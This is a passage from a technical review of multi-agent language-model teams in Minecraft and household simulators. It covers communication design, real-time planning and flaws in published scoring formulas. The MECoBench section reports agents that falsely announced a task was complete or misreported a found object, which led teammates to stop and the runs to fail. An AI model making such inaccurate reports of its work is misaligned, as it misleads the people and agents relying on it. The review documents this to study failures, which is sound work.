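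| Framework and tasks | Score without gate | Score with gate | Actions without gate | Actions with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINDcraft, standard | 31.1% | 35.7% | 396 | 294 |
| MINDcraft, custom | 21.5% | 32.8% | 184 | 134 |
| VillagerAgent, standard | 36.45% | 42.76% | 103 | 76 |
| VillagerAgent, custom | 22.04% | 34.56% | 145 | 92 |

The improvements are consistent, but the custom tests favour the gate. Jian and colleagues divided the 200 MINDcraft episodes equally among four kinds. In one kind the agent can easily solve the problem alone, and in another the request for help always fails, so asking is unnecessary or useless in half the episodes. Only 50 episodes, all of one kind, clearly require help from a teammate.

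The custom VillagerAgent test also switched off the state sharing that VillagerAgent uses instead of messages. That alone would probably lower its score. The gated version could send requests, so part of its lead may come from communicating more than the baseline could.

A smaller doubt is that Jian and colleagues may have copied their score for the standard VillagerAgent baseline. Their figure of 36.45% matches, to two decimal places, the score that Dong and colleagues published for two agents in 2024. If it was copied, the two versions did not run under identical conditions.

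Their tests of individual parts are more informative. On the custom MINDcraft tasks, the average number of messages fell from 78 to 11.

| Version | Score | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 21.5% | 78 |
| Private and public state, no gate | 23.3% | 66 |
| Gate with fixed rules only | 27.5% | 51 |
| Gate with rules and score | 31.4% | 14 |
| Full gate, including the model | 32.8% | 11 |

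The model added only 1.4 points, and sending every problem to it lowered the score to 30.5%. Most of the gain came from plain arithmetic, which takes almost no compute. But the gate also includes a routine for crafting or collecting missing items, and a team that talked freely and had the same routine might have done better than the baseline.

Too little communication also hurt performance. When Jian and colleagues raised the weight on failed requests from 1 to 4, the share of unnecessary requests fell from 16.0% to 12.1%, but the score dropped from 32.8% to 24.2%. Agents were now failing to ask for help when they needed it.

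### The case for more messages

The best evidence that agents need to talk comes from *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents in a household simulator fetch objects and put them in the right places, such as plates in a dishwasher. Unlike most Minecraft agents, these agents see images of their surroundings. Each task has a parallel version, in which every agent can enter every room, and a sequential version, in which each agent can enter only its own rooms and has to hand objects to a teammate at a door.

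Liu and colleagues compared two-agent teams with and without a broadcast step, in which each agent can send the team one message before acting. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Parallel, messages | Parallel, none | Sequential, messages | Sequential, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 71.9% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.8% | 86.5% | 61.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 80.2% | 58.3% | 36.5% | 7.3% |
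| Qwen3-VL 8B | 45.8% | 27.4% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Every model did worse without messages, and three of the four completed almost none of the sequential tasks, because an agent holding a plate at a door cannot hand it over unless its partner comes to the same door. Even when the rooms were open to both agents, a single Gemma agent completed 83.3% of the tasks with the same total number of steps, which was better than it did with a silent partner.

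These results are compatible with Jian and colleagues' finding that fewer messages work better. MECoBench compares sending some messages with sending none, and its prompt tells agents to stay silent when a message would be redundant, speculative or misleading. Jian and colleagues cut messages from 78 to 11 rather than to zero. Messages in MECoBench also don't use any of the team's allotted steps, whereas they take time in a game that keeps running.

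#### Broadcast, discussion or a leader

Liu and colleagues also tested discussion, in which agents speak in turn until they agree, and a leader, which receives reports and gives each agent its next step. On sequential tasks, Gemma completed 82.3% with broadcasts, 81.2% with discussion and 85.4% with a leader. Qwen3-VL 32B completed 36.5%, 33.3% and 39.6% respectively. Each figure covers 96 tasks, so both models completed three more tasks with a leader than with broadcasts. GPT-5.4 completed 76.7% with all three.

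These differences are tiny compared with the effect of having no messages. A simple broadcast is probably enough for two capable agents, and it needs less text. With Gemma, the leader used 28% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per step on parallel tasks than broadcasting did, and discussion used about as many as the leader.

The content of the messages also seems to matter. Success was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in runs where an agent asked another to do something specific, such as fetch the second apple from the kitchen. Broader assignments, such as taking charge of a room, were associated with slightly higher success on parallel tasks and lower success on sequential ones. These are correlations. Success was also lower in runs where agents asked each other questions, but questions were more common in harder tasks and when an agent was stuck, so they probably did not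 cause the lower success.

#### Shared memory and false reports

In MECoBench's shared-memory version, agents write to a common record instead of sending messages. The record lists where each agent is, what it is holding and which job it has claimed. Liu and colleagues found that this used far fewer tokens and raised the success rate of the Qwen3-VL models on parallel tasks, but lowered it on sequential ones. A record of claims works well for stopping two agents from fetching the same plate, but arranging a handover is harder because both agents have to be at the same door at the same time and know that the other is ready.

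This study, whose researchers had no competing framework to promote, also found false reports similar to the invented chest report. An agent falsely announced that the task was complete in only 1.0% of parallel runs and 1.5% of sequential ones, but its teammates believed it and stopped working, and all of those runs failed. In another run, an agent picked up a dish bowl and reported that it had found the wineglass, so the others stopped looking for it. Newer models evidently still make this kind of mistake.

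### Predicting what a partner will do

An agent can sometimes coordinate without a message by predicting what its partner will do. If one cook in Overcooked is walking to the onions, the other can fetch a plate without asking.

ProAgent (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with language models. It infers a teammate's intentions and uses them to choose its own next move. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, it scored higher than four earlier methods in all five Overcooked kitchens. VillagerAgent beat it in all five, most clearly in Forced Coordination, where it scored 120.0 and ProAgent 49.7. Cooks in that kitchen have to pass ingredients to each other, so a wrong prediction about the partner is especially harmful. A central planner that directs both cooks does not need to predict what a partner will do. But Dong and colleagues ran the comparison to test VillagerAgent, their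 own framework, and the two systems differ in much more than prediction.

More recent work trains agents to predict. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* adds a small network $f_\psi$ to each agent:

$$(c_{i,t},\, z_{i,t+1},\, \hat{b}_{i,t},\, \hat{p}_{i,t}) = f_\psi(x_{i,t},\, z_{i,t})$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is what agent $i$ can know at turn $t$, including messages it has received, and $z_{i,t}$ is a memory carried over from earlier turns. The network produces a summary $c_{i,t}$, which the language model uses to choose its action. The network also predicts hidden facts about the task ($\hat{b}_{i,t}$) and the partner's action ($\hat{p}_{i,t}$).

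During training, a program compares both predictions with what happened, using information from the game that the agents could not see. This gives the network feedback at every turn, even when the team earns a reward only at the end. A second component, the critic, uses both agents' summaries to estimate how well the team will do. After training, the critic and the two predictions are no longer needed, and each agent acts on its own summary.

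The researchers tested this on two Minecraft tasks. In one, the gathering task described earlier, the agents have complementary tools. In the other, two agents on opposite sides of a gap build a bridge towards each other. Some pillars in the gap are safe to build on and others are dangerous, and each agent can see only the pillars near it.

| Training | Gathering, success | Bridge, success |
|---|---|---|
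| No predictions | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| Partner's action only | 83.7% | 89.3% |
| Hidden facts only | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| Both predictions | 92.8% | 94.4% |

Predicting the partner helped more with the bridge, where the two halves have to meet, while predicting hidden facts helped more with gathering, where agents have to remember where resources are. Both results make sense, but the tests used only seven maps for gathering and three for the bridge, and the bridge results varied by about ten points between runs.

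Prediction improved a team whose trained agents still sent each other messages, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction can replace messages. The agents also trained together in pairs, and their predictions could be much less accurate with a partner that has different habits or in a team of five.

### Matching the choice to the task

The right arrangement depends mostly on where the missing information is and how expensive it is to act without it.

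| Condition | Suitable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks are independent and a planner sees every agent's state | No messages between agents | News waits for the next plan |
| Agents share the same space and mainly need to avoid duplicating work | Shared memory with claimed jobs | Poor for handovers that need timing |
| Recipes, tools or rooms are divided among agents | Short broadcasts or direct requests | False or incomplete reports |
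| Agents can solve most problems alone, and interruptions are expensive | Messages after a test | Agents may ask too late |
| The same partners repeat the same kind of task | Trained prediction, along with messages | May fail with a new partner |

A team can combine these methods. The stew team could record claimed ingredients in a shared memory and send a direct message only to arrange a handover. When the whole plan depends on one agent's knowledge, such as the only copy of a recipe, that agent should send it at the start, because a teammate may not realise anything is missing. The compass and campfire teams could have avoided their mistakes this way.

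Important reports should come from the game where possible. A program can attach an agent's actual inventory to an offer of a bucket, or check that the goal has been met before passing on a message that the task is complete. Neither step needs an extra model call, and attaching the inventory would have shown that the bucket was missing before Bob's part of the plan depended on it.

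## Planning while the game keeps running

Plans, assignments and messages all come from model calls, and every call takes time. Suppose Alice sees a gold block that will vanish in 30 seconds. She can reach it in 10 seconds and mine it in 2. If the model takes 20 seconds to answer, she needs 32 seconds in total, and the block disappears before she can finish mining it.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls an environment synchronous if it stays unchanged while the model reasons, and real-time if it keeps changing. Let $\mathcal{T}(s, a)$ be the state that follows when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In a synchronous environment, the action applies to the state $s_t$ that the model reasoned about, so the result is $\mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$. In a real-time environment with a delay of $d$ seconds, the result is $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+d}, a_t)$, and a block that the action depends on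 may be gone by then.

### Paused mode and real-time mode

Voyager, the original base agent of AgentVerse, paused the Minecraft server while the model was planning. Li and colleagues never pause theirs. They argue that a real team cannot do so, because everyone else would have to freeze whenever one agent was thinking.

Yi and colleagues' framework has a paused mode, which tests whether the agents make good decisions, and a real-time mode, which tests whether they make them soon enough.

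*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the mode matters. It used a bomb-defusal game in which one agent saw the bomb, another read the manual, and the two could communicate only by text message. Five models, each paired with a copy of itself, tried ten bombs with three or four puzzles each. None of the 50 attempts succeeded in real time, and only two did when the clock stopped during model calls. On bombs with a single puzzle, stopping the clock raised average success from 9.5% to 24.4%. Time pressure hurt these models, which newer ones have since replaced, but most of their failures had other causes.

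Pausing the game also changed how teams failed. A team loses if it makes three mistakes or runs out of time. In real time, only 10% of GPT-5.2's failures came from mistakes, compared with 67% in paused mode. GPT-5.2 often ran out of time before it could make three mistakes, so the low real-time figure doesn't show that it played carefully.

Even in paused mode, the bomb game's clock advanced 3 seconds for every turn of the agent handling the bomb, so a pair that talked too much could run out of time. Parekh and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in both modes because, with it on, models often wrote more than 4,000 tokens per turn, which took about a minute. The paused scores may therefore underestimate what the models could do with unlimited time to think.

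### One thread plans and one acts

Li and colleagues give each agent two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The planning thread calls the model with the system prompt $S$, the agent's observation $O_i$, the team's chat $C$ and the current action $A_i$:

$$A_i^{new},\; flag = \mathrm{LLM}(S, O_i, C, A_i)$$

The model returns a new action and a flag that determines whether to interrupt the current one. The two threads then work together as follows:

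1. The planning thread writes the new action into a buffer that holds only one action. If an older one is still there, the new one replaces it.
2. The planning thread takes a fresh observation and calls the model again.
3. Meanwhile, the acting thread carries out the current action with the recipe library described earlier. When it finishes, it takes whatever action is in the buffer.
4. If the model sets the interrupt flag, the acting thread abandons its current action and takes the new one immediately.

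The single slot stops an agent from working through a queue of outdated plans. If the model proposes coal, then wood, then food while Alice is mining iron, she will go for food next and never carry out the other two plans.

In one of the published examples, an agent called Steve has only 1.2 health points left while attacking a dragon. A human player warns him to stop, and the model sets the interrupt flag and has him eat a golden apple. Without the flag, Steve would have finished the attack before eating, and he might have died first.

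The published pseudocode restarts the acting thread before it puts the new action in the buffer, so the thread could pick up an older plan. Writing the action first would avoid this.

The agents also share a central memory. A program updates each agent's observations about once a second, and the planning thread sends the team a message after each plan. Bob can therefore report a monster while he is still walking, which he could not do if the memory changed only at the end of each action.

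#### How much time this saves

If planning and acting alternate, a task with $n$ actions takes

$$T_s = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(T_{plan}^{(k)} + T_{act}^{(k)}\right)$$

With two threads and no interruptions, it takes

$$T_p = T_{plan}^{(1)} + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\max\left(T_{plan}^{(k)},\, T_{act}^{(k-1)}\right) + T_{act}^{(n)}$$

Planning and acting overlap except during the first plan and the last action. Each step in between takes as long as the slower of the two threads.

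Suppose a task has five actions, and each takes 4 seconds to plan and 20 to carry out. Alternating between planning and acting takes $5 \times (4 + 20) = 120$ seconds, while running them in two threads takes $4 + 4 \times 20 + 20 = 104$. If planning takes 20 seconds and acting takes 5, two threads reduce the total from 125 seconds to $20 + 4 \times 20 + 5 = 105$.

| Planning per action | Acting per action | Alternating | Two threads | Saved |
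|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 20 s | 120 s | 104 s | 16 s |
| 20 s | 5 s | 125 s | 105 s | 20 s |
| 12 s | 12 s | 120 s | 72 s | 48 s |

The saving is largest when planning and acting take equally long, but it is always less than half of the total time. In the first row, nearly all of the planning happens while the agent is acting. Li and colleagues aim for this case. Their recipe library helps because one request can keep an agent busy for minutes, while the model needs only a few seconds. In the second row, the agent still spends most of its time waiting for the model.

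The formulas also assume that a plan made during one action still makes sense when that action ends. If Alice plans how to smelt iron while she is still mining it, and a teammate takes the iron first, she has saved no time. The second thread uses more model calls. At 4 seconds per call, a planner that never stops would make about 26 calls in 104 seconds, compared with five when planning and acting alternate.

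#### How quickly an agent can react

Li and colleagues consider the ability to respond to changes more important than the time saved. Suppose planning takes 4 seconds, an action takes 20 seconds, and a monster appears just after the model has received an observation. If planning and acting alternate, the agent finishes planning, carries out the action and plans again, so it reacts after 28 seconds. If they run at the same time in two threads, it only has to finish the current call and make another, which takes 8 seconds.

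If planning takes 20 seconds and acting takes 5, the same calculation gives 45 seconds when planning and acting alternate and 40 seconds when they run in two parallel threads. An interrupt can stop an action immediately, but only after the model has detected the danger, so this design helps little when the model is slow.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) deal with slow models differently in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Their AgileThinker runs two models at once. One reasons at length about a plan. The other chooses an action at every step without waiting for the finished plan, using the latest observation and whatever the first model has written so far.

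In a version of Overcooked that ran on a real clock, AgileThinker scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for its quick model alone and 0 for its slow model alone. The result supports combining fast and slow reasoning. However, the game moved forward only once every six minutes and the partner was a simple script, so the test was very different from a Minecraft fight between teams of language models.

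### Testing the second thread in combat

Li and colleagues had teams with the two-thread design fight against teams whose agents alternated between planning and acting. Both sides had the same supplies, and each fight ended when one team had lost all its agents. Over ten fights at each team size, the two-thread teams had a significant advantage. The researchers put this down mainly to interruption, which let agents stop an action partway through to switch targets or heal.

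The comparison is fairly well controlled, because both sides used the same model and recipe library. But the teams that planned and acted in turn also could not interrupt an action once it had started, so the fights cannot separate the benefit of interrupting from the benefit of planning during an action. A third team that planned in parallel but always finished its actions would have separated the two.

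The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, in fights against three powerful monsters, with 12 attempts at each. They conclude that both the second thread and the central memory are critical. The version without the memory lacked several things, including teammates' observations, chat and the record of progress, so the test doesn't show which of these the agents needed.

Another test replaced text observations with images, which made the model slower and its observations somewhat less accurate. Teams of ten then defeated the Ender Dragon in 50.0% of attempts, down from 91.7%, and the Wither in 66.7%, down from 100%. They still beat the Elder Guardian every time but took 1.9 minutes instead of 1.2. Planning in parallel did not fully make up for the slower model and less accurate observations.

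### TickingCollabBench in both modes

Yi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on their three tasks, in which lava spreads, blocks vanish and a boss keeps producing new enemies. They ran each model both with a central planner and with distributed planning. The oracle is the hand-written program described earlier, which in the shelter task is given the type, origin and speed of the disaster from the start.

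The table gives success rates, with paused mode first and real-time mode second.

| Task | GPT-5.1, central | GPT-5.1, distributed | DeepSeek-R1, central | DeepSeek-R1, distributed | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% / 15% | 24% / 2% | 26% / 2% | 3% / 1% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% / 5% | 54% / 0% | 65% / 0% | 35% / 1% | 80% |
| Fight a boss | 28% / 6% | 40% / 3% | 37% / 1% | 29% / – | 59% |

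Almost every team failed when the game ran in real time. A model call took about 20 seconds on average. Yi and colleagues say this was often longer than a team had before suffering a loss it could not undo, but the average time before such a loss was at least 25 seconds in each task, so one call would usually fit. However, an agent often needs two calls, one to decide where to look and another to act on what it finds, which together take about 40 seconds.

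The tasks also differ in what held the agents back. With GPT-5.1 and a central planner, the paused score for shelters was 49 points below the oracle's, and real-time play lowered it by another 27. For vanishing blocks, the paused score was only 18 points below the oracle's, but real-time play lowered it by another 57. Faster calls would probably help most with the blocks, while shelters also need better scouting and planning.

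In one shelter episode, the central planner made a mistake that a faster model alone would not fix. It correctly chose stone over wood, sent two agents with pickaxes to mine it and had the other two watch the lava. It then told only one of the miners to build and left the other idle. The team had too little stone to finish the shelter.

### Idle agents and long negotiations

The central planner makes a new plan only after every agent has finished its assigned work. If Alice needs 5 seconds and Bob needs 30, Alice waits 25 seconds for Bob and then another 20 for the model to produce the next plan. By the time her next instruction arrives, 45 seconds after she finished, any block she saw while waiting has probably vanished. The planner is prompted to balance the work, but it cannot predict exactly how long a walk or a fight will take.

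In one episode with vanishing blocks, five agents needed two oak logs and 15 gold blocks. The planner gave the right jobs to the agents with axes and pickaxes but did not allow for how long the blocks would last. Two agents kept arriving too late, while the other three stood idle when they could have been looking for new blocks.

Distributed planning removes the wait for a central planner but adds negotiation. An agent's instructions are to propose an idea, wait for replies, read them and then act, treating silence as agreement. In the prompt's example, the agent waits five steps of game time. Three such rounds would use 15 steps of a 100-step task, even in paused mode, because pausing removes the delay of model calls but not the time agents choose to spend waiting for one another.

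This helps explain why the central planner did better in five of the six paused comparisons. The exception was the boss fight with GPT-5.1, where distributed planning succeeded in 40% of attempts and central planning in 28%, possibly because agents in a fight have to make their own decisions quickly. In distributed planning, agents are prompted to act first during an attack and inform the others afterwards, whereas an injured agent under central control may have to wait for everyone else to finish. But DeepSeek-R1 did better with a central planner in the same fight, so the advantage may depend on the model.

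### Part of the score is the speed of the service

A framework's score in a real-time game depends on how much the model writes before it acts and how quickly the model's provider answers. The provider's speed can change with the hardware and the number of other users, so the same framework could score differently next month without any change to its prompts or code.

Running the game in real time can even change which model performs best. With central planning, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-5.1 at mining and at fighting the boss in paused mode, but GPT-5.1 did better at both in real time. On the single-puzzle bombs, Parekh and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 39.1% in paused mode, GPT-5.2 solved 38.2% and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 20.9%. In real time, Gemini led with 14.5%, followed by Sonnet with 12.7% and GPT-5.2 with 8.2%. Gemini's lead was only two bombs out of 110, but its score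 clearly fell less under time pressure than the other two models' scores did.

Slow calls also cause longer delays in frameworks that make many of them in a row. If three AgentVerse agents each speak once and a further call writes out their assignments, the team makes four calls before anyone moves. This takes 80 seconds at 20 seconds per call, or 16 seconds at 4 seconds per call. VillagerAgent needs one call to split the goal and another to assign the work, which would take 40 or 8 seconds. With the slow service, the lava would arrive before the AgentVerse team finished its calls.

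Controlling the delay can make such comparisons more repeatable. Wen and colleagues move the game forward after a fixed number of generated tokens, whatever hardware the model runs on. In their tests with DeepSeek's service, the number of tokens predicted the running time almost perfectly, at about 0.047 seconds per token. The method works well for comparing frameworks that use the same model, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suitable for comparing models, because models divide text into tokens differently.

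Researchers can also pause the game during each call and then advance it by a set delay, such as 5 or 20 seconds. Running a framework at several delays would show how fast a model has to be for the team to succeed. A test on a live service is still useful to someone who plans to use that service, as long as the researchers publish the response times with the score.

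## Scoring what a team achieved

Suppose three agents are all busy for ten minutes and together place 75 of the 100 blocks in a blueprint. Their completion rate is 75%, but their success rate is zero because the building is unfinished. Their efficiency is 7.5 or 2.5, depending on which framework's formula the researchers use, so two published scores with the same name may measure different things.

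### Completion rate and view hit rate

Dong and colleagues define the completion rate in VillagerBench as a share of checkable indicators:

$$C = \frac{\text{indicators achieved}}{\text{indicators expected}}$$

In construction, each block of the blueprint counts toward the score only if the team places it in the right position and orientation. In cooking, ingredients and actions earn points. In escape rooms, the score depends on how many of each room's conditions the team has met.

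The rate can be high even when the team fails at the part that needs cooperation. Suppose a team earns one point for each of the five stew ingredients and one for crafting the stew. Three agents that collect all five ingredients but never bring them together score 5/6, or 83%.

In construction, the formula also ignores extra blocks. A team that places 80 of 100 blocks correctly and scatters another 40 around the site still scores 80%. The view hit rate corrects for this by comparing the building with the blueprint from $V$ viewpoints:

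$$\text{VHR} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{|C_v \cap E_v|}{|C_v \cup E_v|}$$

Here $C_v$ is what the team built, as seen from viewpoint $v$, and $E_v$ is what should be visible from there. If every block is visible, the team with 40 stray blocks scores $80/140 = 57\%$. But a house with perfect outer walls and no floor could score 100% if all the viewpoints are outside.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. On Dong and colleagues' harder construction task, adding a second agent raised completion but slightly lowered the view hit rate, from 36.3% to 35.6%. Whether the second agent appears to have improved the building therefore depends on which score the researchers use.

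### Two definitions of efficiency

Dong and colleagues divide completion by "total execution time", which most readers would take to mean wall-clock time, $T$. Chai and colleagues, who developed CausalMACE, divide it by the sum of the agents' working times, $t_j$:

$$E_{\text{VillagerAgent}} = \frac{C}{T}, \qquad E_{\text{CausalMACE}} = \frac{C}{\sum_j t_j}$$

For the team in the opening example, the first formula gives $75/10 = 7.5\%$ per wall-clock minute, and the second gives $75/30 = 2.5\%$ per agent-minute.

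Measuring efficiency per wall-clock minute or per agent-minute can lead to opposite conclusions. If a single agent reaches 75% in 20 minutes, its efficiency is 3.75 by either measure. Using three agents then doubles efficiency per wall-clock minute but cuts it by a third per agent-minute. Wall-clock time matters more when the team has little time, such as when lava is approaching, and agent-minutes matter more when each agent costs money.

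Chai and colleagues list VillagerAgent's published efficiency scores unchanged beside their own. For two agents on construction tasks, VillagerAgent scores 3.88 and CausalMACE scores 8.94. If both groups used their formulas as printed, the scores have different units. CausalMACE's score could be as high as 17.9 per wall-clock minute if both agents worked throughout, so the table would understate its lead.

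A rough check suggests that Chai and colleagues added up the agents' times. Their six-agent team's construction scores, discussed earlier, imply about 9.3 minutes of work, or 93 seconds per agent if divided equally. In a separate test with six agents, CausalMACE took an average of 81 seconds on one building and 146 seconds on another. Those times are much closer to 93 seconds than to 9.3 minutes. However, the two buildings may have been unusually quick to build, so confirming this would require the scoring code.

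Under either definition, a few fast runs can dominate the average. Suppose a team finishes one task in 1 minute and another in 20. Its efficiencies are 100 and 5, which average 52.5. An efficiency of 52.5 corresponds to a time of about 2 minutes, but the team's average time is 10.5 minutes. A few fast runs may help explain why VillagerAgent's cooking efficiency tripled from 6.98 with two agents to 21.90 with three, while completion rose only from 73.8% to 85.3%.

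In the escape rooms, Gemini Pro completed less than GPT-4 but scored slightly higher on efficiency (153.3 compared with 149.4). Dong and colleagues attribute Gemini Pro's high efficiency to its faster responses.

### A balance formula that cannot give the published scores

The balance score is meant to show whether agents were busy for similar lengths of time. Dong and colleagues first rescale the times so that the least busy agent gets 0 and the busiest gets 1. They then subtract the standard deviation, $\sigma$, from 1:

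$$t'_j = \frac{t_j - t_{min}}{t_{max} - t_{min}}, \qquad B = 1 - \sigma(t')$$

If two agents work for different lengths of time, their rescaled times are always 0 and 1, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is therefore 50% whether they worked for 9 and 10 minutes or for 1 and 10. If their times are equal, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Dong and colleagues report an average balance of 95.4% for two agents on construction tasks. The printed formula could produce this only if ties counted as 100% and the agents tied exactly in about nine runs out of ten. For three agents whose times are not all equal, the formula gives between 53% and 59%, but the reported construction score is 89.8%. These scores almost certainly come from a different calculation that is not among the printed equations.

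CausalMACE's version replaces the busiest agent's time with the maximum time allowed for the task, $T_{max}$. Its printed equation takes the standard deviation separately for each agent, which would always give zero and a perfect score. The sensible reading is to take it over the whole team:

$$B = 1 - \sigma\left(\frac{t_j - t_{min}}{T_{max} - t_{min}}\right)$$

This version does distinguish even from uneven teams, but a long time limit makes almost any team look balanced.

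| Working times of two agents | VillagerAgent's formula | CausalMACE's formula, 20-minute limit | CausalMACE's formula, 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 minutes | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 and 10 minutes | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 0 and 10 minutes | 50% | 75% | 92% |

In the last row, one agent does nothing and the team still scores 92%. CausalMACE's published scores of 86% to 96% are therefore hard to interpret without the time limits.

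Chai and colleagues also report different balance scores for VillagerAgent than Dong and colleagues published. For three agents on cooking tasks, the scores are 63.4% and 84.4% respectively. Chai and colleagues must have recalculated the scores or run new tests, though they kept the original efficiency figures.

### Agent contribution rate

Busy agents may achieve nothing, so VillagerBench also scores how evenly agents contribute items in its cooking tasks. Despite its name, the agent contribution rate does not measure how much the team contributed:

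$$\text{ACR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma - \sigma_{min}}{\sigma_{max} - \sigma_{min}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the agents' contributions. Chai and colleagues define $\sigma_{min}$ as its value when all agents contribute equally, which is zero, and $\sigma_{max}$ as its value when one agent does everything.

Suppose three agents contribute the five stew ingredients, and each ingredient counts equally.

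| Ingredients from Alice, Bob and Charlie | ACR |
|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 0% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 60% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 80% |
| 1, 1, 1, with two ingredients missing | 100% |

Five ingredients cannot be shared equally among three agents, so a team that collects all five can score at most 80%, while a team that stops after three can score 100%.

The measure also gives higher scores to teams whose agents contribute evenly, though an uneven split is sometimes sensible. If Alice is standing next to a chest with four of the ingredients, she should probably take all four. An agent that scouts for rabbits or carries food between teammates may help without contributing any items of its own. A low score is a reason to check the log, but it does not show that the team divided the work badly.

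### Token cost counts success twice

Dong and colleagues also wanted to know whether VillagerAgent's better results justified the text its model generated. They define token cost as

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{tokens per action}}{(\text{score} + 1) + \text{number of actions}}$$

VillagerAgent's average token cost was 1.79 and AgentVerse's was 10.3, even though VillagerAgent used more tokens per action (126 compared with 107). Its token cost was lower because the formula divides by the score and the number of actions. Completing more of the task therefore improves both a framework's completion rate and its token cost.

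Dividing by the number of actions is also a problem, because the numerator is already an average per action. In the made-up example below, all three teams use 120 tokens per action.

| Team | Score | Actions | Total tokens | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 2,400 | 1.19 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 2,400 | 2.93 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 12,000 | 0.99 |

Teams A and B use the same amount of text, but B costs more than twice as much as A. Team C uses five times as many tokens as B and achieves no more, yet it costs the least.

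Similarly, in the published results, AgentVerse's cost fell from 17.76 on easy tasks to 4.32 on hard ones, even though its tokens per action hardly changed. Hard tasks probably took more actions, which lowers the cost under this formula.

An average of about 120 tokens per action almost certainly excludes the prompts, which contain the task, the surroundings and the agent's recent history. Frameworks that pass a lot of information between agents may use most of their tokens on prompts. Total tokens, with prompts and generated text listed separately, would be easier to interpret.

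### MindAgent's collaboration score

The measures so far score a team on a fixed amount of work. *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead tests how well a team copes as its workload grows. In its text-based kitchen game, CuisineWorld, one language model, the dispatcher, gives every agent its next command. A new order arrives every $\tau$ steps, and orders expire if the agents take too long.

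Gong and colleagues reason that a good dispatcher should keep up until there are far more orders than the kitchen can handle. They run the game at $M$ different intervals, normally five, and average the share of orders completed:

$$\text{CoS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\text{completed}(\tau_i)}{\text{completed}(\tau_i) + \text{failed}(\tau_i)}$$

Suppose a team completes 100%, 100%, 90%, 40% and 20% of its orders as the interval between them shortens. Its collaboration score is the average, 70%. A team that completes 70% at every interval gets the same score, although the first team is better in a quiet kitchen and the second in a busy one. Reporting all five percentages would show this difference.

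The score also depends on the chosen intervals, which differ between game levels. If the researchers replaced the most hectic setting with another relaxed one, the first team's score would rise to 86% without any change in its play. An order that is still open when the game ends counts as neither completed nor failed. A team that completes four orders, lets two expire and leaves four open scores 67% for that run, although it has served only 40% of its customers.

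Despite its name, the score measures how many orders the kitchen serves, not how much the agents help one another, so agents that each cook whole dishes alone could score very well. The single dispatcher sees everything, so the test involves no negotiation between agents. The test is most useful for finding the workload at which central planning fails.

### Which actions contributed to success

A final score cannot show whether a successful team worked well together or wasted most of its effort. Shu and colleagues address this in AgentWorld with a measure they call causal collaboration effectiveness, or CCE. It is the share of all the team's actions that helped produce the result:

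$$\text{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all actions, including chat messages, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set that contributed. A language model, GPT-4.1, builds $\mathcal{C}$ by working backwards through the log:

1. It picks out the action that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the magic staff.
2. It looks through each earlier round for actions that made an already selected action possible. Making the sticks counts, as does handing over the logs for them.
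3. It continues to the first round, adding every action that helped with a later contributing action.

In one run of the staff task, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, so the CCE was 44.4%.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.320 over all tasks. It failed almost half of them, and every failed task counts as zero, however useful the model's early actions were. Shu and colleagues nevertheless take the average to mean that less than a third of its actions contributed to success.

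| Model | CCE, all tasks | CCE, successful tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.125 | about 0.63* |

*Calculated from its overall CCE and its 20% success rate.

When Gemini's teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed to the success. DeepSeek comes last in the first column mainly because it failed most often. When it succeeded, it wasted no more effort than Gemini, although it may have solved mostly easier tasks. A fair comparison of wasted effort would use only tasks that all the models completed.

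#### How far to trust the judge

Asking a model whether one action made another possible is more precise than asking it to rate teamwork from 1 to 5. Shu and colleagues had a person label 84 actions from 11 tasks, and the person agreed with GPT-4.1 on 82% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84% of 7,298 decisions. This agreement is high enough to detect large differences between scores, but not to distinguish a score of 0.61 from one of 0.63.

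The four models also kept the same ranking when Shu and colleagues tried three different judges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge does not affect which tasks score zero, and the ranking by CCE is the same as the ranking by success rate. Checking whether the ranking on successful tasks alone also stays the same would be more informative.

The judge is instructed to include any action that was even somewhat helpful, so Shu and colleagues treat CCE as an upper limit on the share of useful actions. However, even a perfect team could score well below 100% on a task whose steps have to happen one after another, because every agent acts in every round, whether or not it can contribute. In the staff task, for example, the woodworker has nothing to craft until the first logs arrive.

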